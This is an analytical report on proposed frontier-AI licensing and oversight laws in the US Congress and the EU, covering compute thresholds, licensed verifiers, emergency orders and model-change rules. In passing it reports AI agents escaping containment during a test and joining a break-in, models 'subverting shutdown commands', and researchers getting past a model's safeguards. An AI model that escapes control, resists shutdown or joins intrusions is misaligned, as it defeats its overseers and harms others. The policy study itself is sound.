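The main objection is that dangerous models may arrive before there is enough evidence to set a standard. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks by September 2026, and nobody would want to learn about the risk of biological weapons from a series of incidents. An authority that begins with plans therefore also needs the power to stop a model quickly. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would provide that power, because the commerce secretary would have to explain the danger in writing but would not need an agreed estimate of its probability.

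## Who grants permission and who checks it: proposals in the US Congress

No federal law in the United States requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Most of the proposals before Congress in December 2026 would not add such a requirement, but would give someone the power to test or stop a model. They differ on who should have that power.

The idea of reviewing models before their release predates the current bills in Congress. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues from both parties introduced S. 5616, which would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to examine frontier models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

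### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it covers | Stage at which it can block a model | Who decides, and by what test | Sanction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Release | The Energy Department tests the system, but there is no pass mark | At least $1 million a day | Referred to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
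| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Obernolte, Trahan) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for bigger companies | Training, internal use or release, in an emergency | The commerce secretary, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Up to $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million and possible prison for defying an emergency order | Introduced in July 2026, under revision |
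| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (Lieu, Moran) | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year | Operation, after an incident | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting other agencies | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | In a House committee |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | "Covered foundation models", under Commerce Department rules | Release | The National Security Agency (NSA) reviews dangerous cyber and weapons abilities | No release until the developer follows NSA's recommendations | Introduced on 10 November, in two House committees |
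| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Superintelligence, and "advanced AI" during a pause | Development and release | A new cabinet-level agency, under rules still to be written | "Corporate death penalty", and up to 20 years in prison | Announced in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models from developers with high AI revenue or spending | Release or use | A federal judge, on a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or huge damage | A court order halting the model | Private draft, shared with members of Congress |

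Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar also have a draft, and there is an outline for a SAFE AI Act.

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a licence for models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. NSA would have 30 days to evaluate it and could take 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This default protects developers from delays at an understaffed agency, but those same delays could let a dangerous model reach the public. President Trump's order of June 2026 offers a voluntary version, in which developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners.

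Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes an Energy Department programme, to be set up within 90 days, that would test the most powerful AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Congress Docket gives the threshold for coverage as 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing a system, but a bad result would not by itself keep it off the market. Congress would decide later what to do with the results. Under the text on congress.wiki, the energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent form of oversight, with options that include nationalisation if superintelligence seems likely to arise.

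The Sanders–Casar bill uses technology-neutral language for its ban. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That could describe models already on sale, depending on what counts as a broad range. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, a capability that would be very hard to test safely. The bill would halt development of "advanced AI" until the new agency had rules and a process for reviewing models, but the summary does not define the term or specify what a developer would have to show.

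The sponsors have also described the ban in two different ways. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands" among those banned. Under the summary, the agency would instead supervise the removal of such abilities. If a model resisted being switched off, its developer would have to destroy it under the first description but could repair it under the second.

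The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents got out during a structured test, and one of the models involved was unreleased, so the bill might not have applied to the break-in that prompted it.

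Of these proposals, Anthropic's draft would make it hardest to block a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could do so, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to show that the model could foreseeably and soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the department and regularly review each covered developer.

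All the bills introduced so far will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Lieu wants his bill passed before then. Democrats will hold both chambers from January, and Lau and colleagues put the margins at 259–173 or more in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that both parties' interest in AI safety creates openings for legislation, but that the scope and timing of any legislation are uncertain because a Republican president would still have to sign it.

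### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as broad, with sections on the workforce and AI literacy. The July bill focuses on frontier models.

The bill's text, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses only training compute to determine which models it covers, although some press reports say that it covers systems by their capabilities. It applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates.

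| Tier | Money test over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, register, and normally report every three months on risks from internal use |
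| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) for continuing assessment |

A company must meet both the revenue and AI spending thresholds to move up a tier. The well-funded start-up from the comparison of state laws, with revenue of $20 million a year and AI spending of $1.5 billion, would begin in the lowest tier. After three years at that level, it would have earned $60 million in total and would become a large developer. In California, where the threshold is $500 million in revenue in one year, it would still have only the lighter duties.

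The yearly auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, as in Illinois. The IVO must judge whether that framework, and the company's risk management more generally, is good enough under the bill's standard, which balances benefits against catastrophic risk.

Registration is the closest the bill comes to licensing developers. As in New York, a large developer would need a current disclosure statement on file, but officials would have no procedure for refusing one. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is less than 0.4% of the minimum AI spending for the tier.

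The bill would have covered more of the Hugging Face case than either the state laws or the AI Kill Switch Act. It treats loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not the developer has released the model. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, so OpenAI's report would have been due by 23 July if the agents' model was above the compute threshold. The bill has no specific rule on containment. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was trying to add one and wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. On 16 September, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) announced an appeal for faster action on AI.

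### Licensing the verifiers

A private body that wants to be an IVO would apply to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.

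An IVO would then report on each client at least every six months:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, with any corrections it recommends.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do.
3. Within seven days of that answer, the IVO gives its opinion on whether the response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its own account, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

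Suppose an IVO finds a developer's security too weak to stop criminals from stealing its best model, and the developer promises to fix the problem next year. The IVO can call this inadequate, and the public will probably learn of it. But the developer may release the model in the meantime, because these steps don't make release depend on a favourable opinion. The only way the IVO can seek to block the release is to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, which it must do within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

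Licensing the checkers avoids a queue of models waiting for approval, because officials would have to approve only a small number of assessment plans instead of every release. However, a model could be in use for months before a regular report covered it. The bill reduces this gap by requiring a supplemental report within seven days if an IVO decides that new abilities or other changes have invalidated its earlier findings. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.

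It also moves the technology-specific detail out of the statute, which names no benchmark or pass mark. Each IVO would propose its own. One might rely on simulated cyberattacks and another on inspecting the developer's safeguards. This would let methods improve without an act of Congress and show which ones work, but two IVOs might reach different conclusions about the same model. The Under Secretary is supposed to limit the differences by setting minimum requirements.

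A developer could exploit those differences because it chooses its own IVO. The bill bars developers from tying the yearly auditor's fee to the result, but it leaves the corresponding rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. Very few companies would be in the top tier, so an IVO might have only three clients and could lose a third of its income by displeasing one.

The threat of losing the licence creates an opposite incentive. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified do not achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives it a reason to be thorough, and perhaps to recommend more corrections than a model needs.

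A careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its licence. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, though, few organisations might accept the work, since one missed danger could bankrupt them.

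Assessments would also start late. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first suitable one was licensed. If that happened in October 2027, the duty would begin in October 2028. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report each year on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they are independent.

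In a statement preserved by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. She praised its auditing provisions but wanted further improvements.

### Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the training, internal use or release of any model above the compute threshold, whichever tier its developer was in. The secretary would start by issuing a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger left too little time.

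A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The decision is due within 30 days of the request. If the developer waits until day 10 and the secretary takes the full 30 days, the decision comes on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses.

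A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, by making a new finding. A model could be off the market for 135 days before the first renewal. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them.

Except for constitutional claims, a developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order had replaced it. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval first. Acting without that approval makes sense if a model is already helping someone attack a power grid. But if the secretary is wrong, the developer may lose up to 45 days of sales without a judge having looked at the evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to a different department, so if Congress passed both bills, it would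 have to decide which one took precedence.

An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so developers could not use distillation to evade it. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

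The FRONTIER Act would make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This responds to the kind of dispute that arose over Claude Fable 5, when Anthropic received a letter that gave no specific reason for the licence requirement and no criteria for lifting it. A developer could ask a court to strike down such a letter if it rested substantially on catastrophic risk. The government might answer that it had acted for another reason, such as foreign military use, and it could then still use the export rules.

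### The revisions of 19 November

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, written in July, names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause is aimed at. The audit category includes any catastrophic-risk requirement that a developer obtain "approval" in connection with training or releasing a model, so states could not create their own licence for this purpose.

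On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that turns the clause into what Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls "floor preemption". The federal act would override state laws that protect the public less than it does, but leave stronger ones in place. For example, the federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline, while a state could still require reports within 24 hours. A state might also be able to require a licence for frontier models, because that would be stricter than anything in the bill. Trahan had not published revised text by the end of November, so the wording could still rule this out.

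The change makes the bill easier for Lieu and other Democrats to support, since Lieu has said he would reject federal standards that stop states from setting stricter ones. It also makes the bill less attractive to companies that want one national rule. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

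### Objections to licensing, and replies

#### Barriers to entry

Some of the costs of getting a licence are the same for large and small applicants. If an application takes $10 million in tests and staff time, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 50% for a start-up with $20 million. Waiting for a licence is also expensive for a small company with one product and limited funding from investors.

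The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in a release preserved by Capitol Releases that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and spares start-ups. The exemption largely works for the bill's expensive duties, which start at $1 billion in AI spending. As with any size threshold, the argument for it weakens as dangerous abilities become cheaper.

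#### Capture by incumbents

Established companies may also shape a licensing system to suit themselves. Critics could point out that OpenAI's chief executive proposed licences in 2023 and that Anthropic has now written a bill. The duties in Anthropic's draft would fall on Anthropic and a few rivals, not on newcomers, so the simplest version of this criticism does not apply. The draft would still help Anthropic in other ways, by making it hard for the government to stop a model and by overriding some state laws.

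Capture can also happen after a law passes, for instance if officials hope to work for the companies they supervise. Outside verifiers do not remove this risk, since they depend on the same companies for their fees. Congress could reduce the risk by having the government assign an IVO to each developer and pay the IVOs from a levy on all developers. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers for the cost of registration, so a levy would not be a big step.

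#### Open-weight models

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot control how others use them. A licence that held them responsible for every later use would therefore amount to a ban on open release, and researchers and small companies would lose models they can inspect and adapt. A US licence also would not stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices but not private ones.

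The FRONTIER Act treats releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new public report but not permission. An emergency order could stop a developer from publishing weights, but it would be of little use after publication, because a stranger running a downloaded copy is probably not acting with the developer. A licence for open models would therefore have to come before publication, and it would not solve the problem of foreign models.

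#### Too little expertise

Agencies may lack people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them, especially as developers can pay much higher salaries. Private verifiers can hire more freely and specialise. But Gottheimer argued in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. This matters most for weapons, where a proper test may require classified knowledge.

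The government would also need experts under the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether an applicant's methods can detect a catastrophic risk, which is much the same question as whether a model poses one. Advisory panels could help, and a small staff could review a few plans more carefully than it could review dozens of models. It seems sensible to have IVOs examine a company's management and safeguards, and a government laboratory test its models for weapons knowledge.

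#### Why not rely on penalties afterwards?

A more general objection is that courts can punish careless developers without requiring developers to get permission first. The main reply is that some harms are too large for the developer to pay for. Suppose a company worth $2 billion could spend $30 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $50 billion catastrophe by one in a thousand. The precaution is worth 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million to society. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so it saves only 0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million in expected damages. If it cares only about money, it will not spend the $30 million.

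Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers could price the risk, but the wide range of current estimates suggests that they would struggle to. No payment can fully compensate people who are killed. A licence can require a precaution in advance, but whoever grants it must know that the precaution works and that a cheaper one does not. Little is known yet about which precautions work for frontier models, which is one reason to start with emergency powers and outside assessment, and to require permission for particular activities as the evidence improves.

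## Keeping thresholds, tests and approvals current

A licensing rule for frontier AI can go out of date in three ways. The compute threshold may stop picking out the models that legislators worried about, the tests may stop distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones, and developers may change a model after an authority has approved it. Current laws and bills have procedures for all three, but some can correct a mistake in only one direction.

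### Who can move a threshold

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | The European Commission, by delegated act | Up or down | "When necessary" |
| California, SB 53 | The legislature, after recommendations from the state's Department of Technology | Up or down | Recommendations every year, the first by 1 January 2027 |
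| S. 2938 | Congress, by joint resolution | Up or down | Whenever Congress acts |
| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by regulation | Up only | A review at least every two years |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | A state agency | Up or down | From January 2027 |

A delegated act lets the European Commission change details of an EU law without new legislation. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and they can extend this by another three. Article 51 requires the Commission to adopt such acts when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, but sets no deadline.

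California's Department of Technology can only advise, so a bill has to pass before anything changes. Under S. 2938, a change needs a joint resolution passed by both chambers of Congress and signed by the president, the same steps as an ordinary law. SB 1047 would have given an agency more power. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the agency could have set a new compute threshold but not changed the bill's $100 million cost requirement. If it had set no threshold, the original 10²⁶ operations would have remained. Under all five procedures, the old number stays if no one acts, which favours whoever benefits from it.

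### What an upward-only power can fix

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary "increase" but not lower the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the revenue and spending thresholds that sort developers into tiers.

Suppose that by 2029 developers have trained 120 models with more than 10²⁶ operations each, and most of those models are ordinary by then. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold to 10²⁷, leaving perhaps a dozen models above it. A power to raise thresholds but not lower them can therefore correct for growth in training runs. It can also correct for inflation, which would otherwise bring smaller and smaller companies over a fixed revenue threshold.

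The Under Secretary cannot correct for more efficient training, which lets developers reproduce a dangerous ability with less compute each year. Once a model with that ability can be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, they cannot bring it under the Act. The Under Secretary also cannot bring in a developer whose spending falls below the $1 billion threshold because chips have become cheaper.

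The bill's instructions for choosing a threshold can conflict with this limit. The Under Secretary must choose the threshold that best covers models presenting catastrophic risk and excludes others, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Following these instructions could lead to a lower threshold, which the bill does not allow, so better algorithms can count only as a reason to leave the threshold unchanged.

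It is also unclear whether the Under Secretary could reverse a mistaken increase. The Act lets the Under Secretary increase the number it specifies, 10²⁶. If the threshold had been raised to 10²⁷, cutting it to 5 × 10²⁶ may be lawful, because it would still be above the specified number. But the review held every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted, and a developer that the increase had just exempted from the Act would have good reason to sue over the cut.

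Raising the compute threshold would have another drawback, because the commerce secretary's emergency orders apply only to models above it. An Under Secretary who wanted to spare developers audits and paperwork could instead raise the revenue and spending thresholds, which would keep the models subject to emergency orders.

The restriction is still defensible, since Congress may reasonably not want an official to extend the Act to universities and small companies without a vote. But the law then needs another way to cover a dangerous model trained with little compute, such as a power like the Commission's to designate individual models, and the FRONTIER Act has none.

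After some changes in AI development, adjusting the number will not keep a compute threshold useful. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which developers reuse the same base models and improve them with additional training that uses little compute. Capabilities would then advance while total compute hardly changed. Lowering the threshold would cover many more models without identifying the most capable ones, so a government would have to replace the measure itself, as US export officials eventually did with MTOPS.

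### The EU threshold after April 2026

The Commission does not appear to have changed its threshold of 10²⁵ operations since Bertuzzi called it outdated in April 2026. Its online copy of the Act still had the old figure in late November. That copy includes changes only up to 27 July, but there has been no sign of a later delegated act. The Commission's planned 2026 review was on an internal list of priorities, which according to LexisNexis gave lower priority to work on the Act's systemic-risk criteria.

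In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, Erben and three other outside experts recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. The study, which the centre published in October 2025, includes a note that it does not represent the position of the Commission or of the centre's editors.

Their main reason was the number of models. An authority can examine only so many properly, so they thought the threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced. They projected that between 25 and 2,007 models would pass 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026. That range is too wide to give a good estimate of the true number, but even its lower end is above their target. A threshold of 10²⁶ would leave out Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

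In *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice explain that they also assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. If the threshold stays where it is, companies well behind the frontier may have to follow procedures designed for the leaders.

Erben and colleagues recognise that more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but they add that society may adapt. For example, a model that can find flaws in hospital software becomes less dangerous once hospitals have fixed those flaws, even though its abilities are the same.

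The study therefore considers what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to give early warning of new abilities needs to cover only the largest training runs, but one meant to cover every model with a given ability has to fall over time. The study favours early warning, with cheaper copies handled mainly through other rules and a lower threshold as a last resort. A government that did lower the threshold could exempt older models by adding a condition on training date. A licence meant to keep a weapons ability away from criminals would depend mostly on those other rules, which the study does not design.

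The case for frequent reviews is easier to accept. The study reports that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, or slightly more than doubled every six months. At that rate, compute would grow 16- to 25-fold over the two years that the FRONTIER Act allows between reviews.

### A threshold tied to the largest training run

A legislature could avoid repeated revisions by making the threshold relative. Erben and colleagues consider setting it at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The table uses invented models to show how this would work if the largest run took 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 and grew fourfold each year.

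| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁷ |
| Threshold | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| Model A (8 × 10²⁵, trained in 2026) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The leading model of 2026 (5 × 10²⁶) | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Model B (10²⁶, trained in 2027) | Does not exist yet | Not covered | Not covered |

The number of covered models should stay manageable without anyone having to predict how fast training runs will grow. But Model A leaves coverage after about four months, even though it is no safer. If it could help an amateur attack a hospital in January, it can still do so in June. Even the leading model of 2026 leaves coverage after about 20 months.

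The law can also miss new models, such as Model B, that are more capable than ones it used to cover. If training methods improved threefold between 2026 and 2027, Model B would be about as capable as a 2026 model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That would make it much more capable than Model A, but the law never covers it.

A relative threshold also depends on what companies disclose. If the leading developer announced a run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026 instead of 5 × 10²⁶, the threshold would quadruple and several of the developer's own smaller models might fall below it. A company planning a run of 10²⁶ could not be sure whether it would need a licence, because that would depend on its rivals. Erben and colleagues suggest using the trend across several frontier models, which would make a single announcement matter less.

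A law could prevent models from dropping out of coverage by fixing their status at the time of training. Model A would then stay covered until its developer showed that it could not cause the specified harm, or that the harm no longer needed controlling. This would lengthen the list of covered models. An authority that added 15 models a year and removed none would have 60 after four years, although it could ask much less of the developers of old ones. Fixing a model's status would not help with Model B, for which the authority would still need a capability test.

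A law has better reason to stop covering a model when controlling it no longer serves a purpose than when other developers' training runs have grown. Under the unused US rule on exporting model weights, a closed model would have become exempt once a more powerful model was free to download, by which point controlling the closed model would have achieved little.

### Replacing tests that no longer work

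Tests can become useless faster than thresholds, since a benchmark that every new model passes cannot distinguish a dangerous model from an ordinary one. The FRONTIER Act leaves updating the tests to the IVOs, the licensed private bodies that would assess the largest developers. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if he or she finds that technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete.

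Suppose an IVO relies on a simulated attack on a company network, and by 2028 every frontier model completes it in ten out of ten attempts. Unless the IVO has a harder test ready, the Under Secretary must either revoke its licence or accept reports based on a test that no longer measures the risk. Revoking the licence could leave a developer without an assessor, and there may be only two or three other IVOs, all with the same problem.

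The Under Secretary would probably warn an IVO before making a formal finding. The bill allows for this, because the licensing regulations must set out when an IVO has to take corrective action as well as when it loses its licence. Expert panels on particular risks would advise on revocations. The regulations could also require each IVO to replace a test before models reached the test's ceiling, for example once two models had scored above 80%. Without such a rule, the threat of revocation gives an IVO a reason to defend its old tests.

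### Depending on outside standards

Legislators often leave technical detail to private standards bodies, which can revise their standards without a vote in parliament. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal duty. The law can then remain fairly technology-neutral while engineers keep the standard current.

The standards bodies have been slower than the legislators. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked these bodies for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then a new one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The rest were still in development, and the lack of standards was one reason for postponing the rules on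 high-risk systems.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to the Code of Practice instead, but European Parliament Research notes that following the Code does not create the same legal presumption as following standards. A code is easier to revise than a standard. The Code's safety drafters wanted a procedure for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases, with the AI Office issuing guidance between updates.

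When a US federal regulation incorporates a private standard, it normally adopts a particular edition, and later editions have no legal force until the agency amends the regulation. This prevents a private body from changing the law by itself, but it can also keep an old test in force after its publisher has abandoned it. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by requiring large developers to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" standards and best practices. That wording will not go out of date, although developers may disagree about which practices are widely accepted.

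### When a changed model becomes a new one

An approval covers the model that the authority examined. Developers then add tools, retrain the model or let customers adapt it, so the law has to specify which changes require further review.

The European Commission's one-third rule compares the compute that another company adds to a model with the model's original total. The FRONTIER Act instead uses the concept of a "substantial modification", a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are allowing users to fine-tune the model in a new way, releasing its weights and adding a feature. The table applies both rules to an invented model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

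| Change | EU one-third rule | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| The developer lets the model use the internet | No new provider, but the developer's existing duties continue | Probably a substantial modification |
| The developer publishes the weights | The same | A substantial modification if it makes a new risk assessment necessary |
| An outsider uses 10²² operations to remove the safeguards | No new provider | Probably no duty, because the outsider is not a frontier developer |
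| An outsider uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to improve its Portuguese | The outsider becomes a provider | The outsider probably becomes a frontier developer |

The EU test is technology-specific and easy to apply, but it gives the wrong result in the last two rows, imposing duties for the harmless change and none for the dangerous one. It can also miss small changes that add up. If two companies in turn each train a model further using 30% of the original compute, neither seems to become a provider, although together they have increased its training compute by 60%.

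The FRONTIER Act's test tracks risk more closely, since new tools can make a model more dangerous without further training. But the test is somewhat circular, because a developer must assess a change if the change makes an assessment necessary. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write clearer criteria.

A third approach would compare the model's behaviour before and after a change. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published six studies that include a framework for classifying modified models by changes in their behaviour. This could identify the model without safeguards if somebody tested it, but it would bring back the problem of unreliable capability scores.

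Whoever takes responsibility for a modified system needs information from the company that built it. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the 2026 amendments require the original provider of a high-risk system to give a new provider technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow some access for testing. A licensing law for frontier models could include the same duty.

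Frequent model changes would be a particular problem under the American AI Security Act, whose government reviews would take 30 days or more. A developer that substantially changed its model every month would spend nearly the whole year under review. The same reviews could delay safety fixes, such as the new classifier that Anthropic trained for Fable 5 within weeks of learning that researchers had got past the old safeguards.

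### Approving changes in advance

Under US medical device law, the FDA can approve some changes to a device in advance. It normally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress expressly allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no further submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

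Suppose that a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The figures are invented.

1. **Describe the changes.** The company wants to retrain the software on scans from two new makes of scanner. Its purpose will stay the same.
2. **Write the protocol.** The company specifies where the new scans will come from, how it will retrain the software and how it will test the result. The new version must find at least 92% of bleeds in 500 scans that contain one, and raise false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy scans. The protocol also covers how hospitals will learn of an update.
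3. **Assess the impact.** The company explains the benefits and risks of each change, including how several changes might interact, and how the tests will control the risks.
4. **Get approval.** The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device.
5. **Make the change.** A retrained version finds 94% of bleeds with 6% false alarms. The company records the results and releases it without asking again.
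6. **Stop at the limits.** Another version finds 95% of bleeds but has 10% false alarms, so the company cannot release it under the plan. A version that looks for tumours would need a new submission because its purpose is different.

The plan is performance-based within limits the FDA has approved. To guard against gradual drift from one product to the next, Congress also required a competitor claiming that its device is equivalent to an older one to compare it only with the version the FDA authorised, not with a version changed under a plan.

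If a company can keep retaking a test with a fixed pass mark, it may eventually pass by chance. A version that finds 90% of bleeds has about an 8% chance of reaching a 92% pass mark on a sample of 500. If the company tested ten such versions, each on a fresh sample, the chance of at least one passing would be slightly better than even. A careful plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require the company to report failures.

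A frontier AI licence could use similar plans. The authority might approve in advance any update that adds a language or strengthens a safeguard, as long as the model's scores on agreed cyberattack tests did not rise. Adding tools, publishing weights or doing much more reinforcement learning would need a new application. Officials could then spend their time on the changes most likely to matter.

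The method should work less well for frontier models than for brain scans, because scan software does one task and the company knows which errors to count. Retraining a general-purpose model might give it an ability that none of the agreed tests measures. The plan would need broader checks for unexpected abilities, and the authority would need a way to suspend the plan. The plan could cover only narrow changes at first and expand as the authority learned which changes had caused problems.

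### The price of flexibility

#### Legal certainty

Developers need to know the rules before they reserve chips and begin a training run, which Erben and colleagues say typically takes two to six months. The FRONTIER Act delays any change in a threshold until at least 180 days after the final rule is published. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, with an emergency procedure for surprises. Notice matters most when a threshold falls, because a developer could otherwise need a licence halfway through training. The FRONTIER Act permits only increases, for which notice matters less.

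Guidelines are quicker to change than legislation but offer less certainty. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission could therefore replace the one-third rule without a delegated act, but a court could disagree with the rule.

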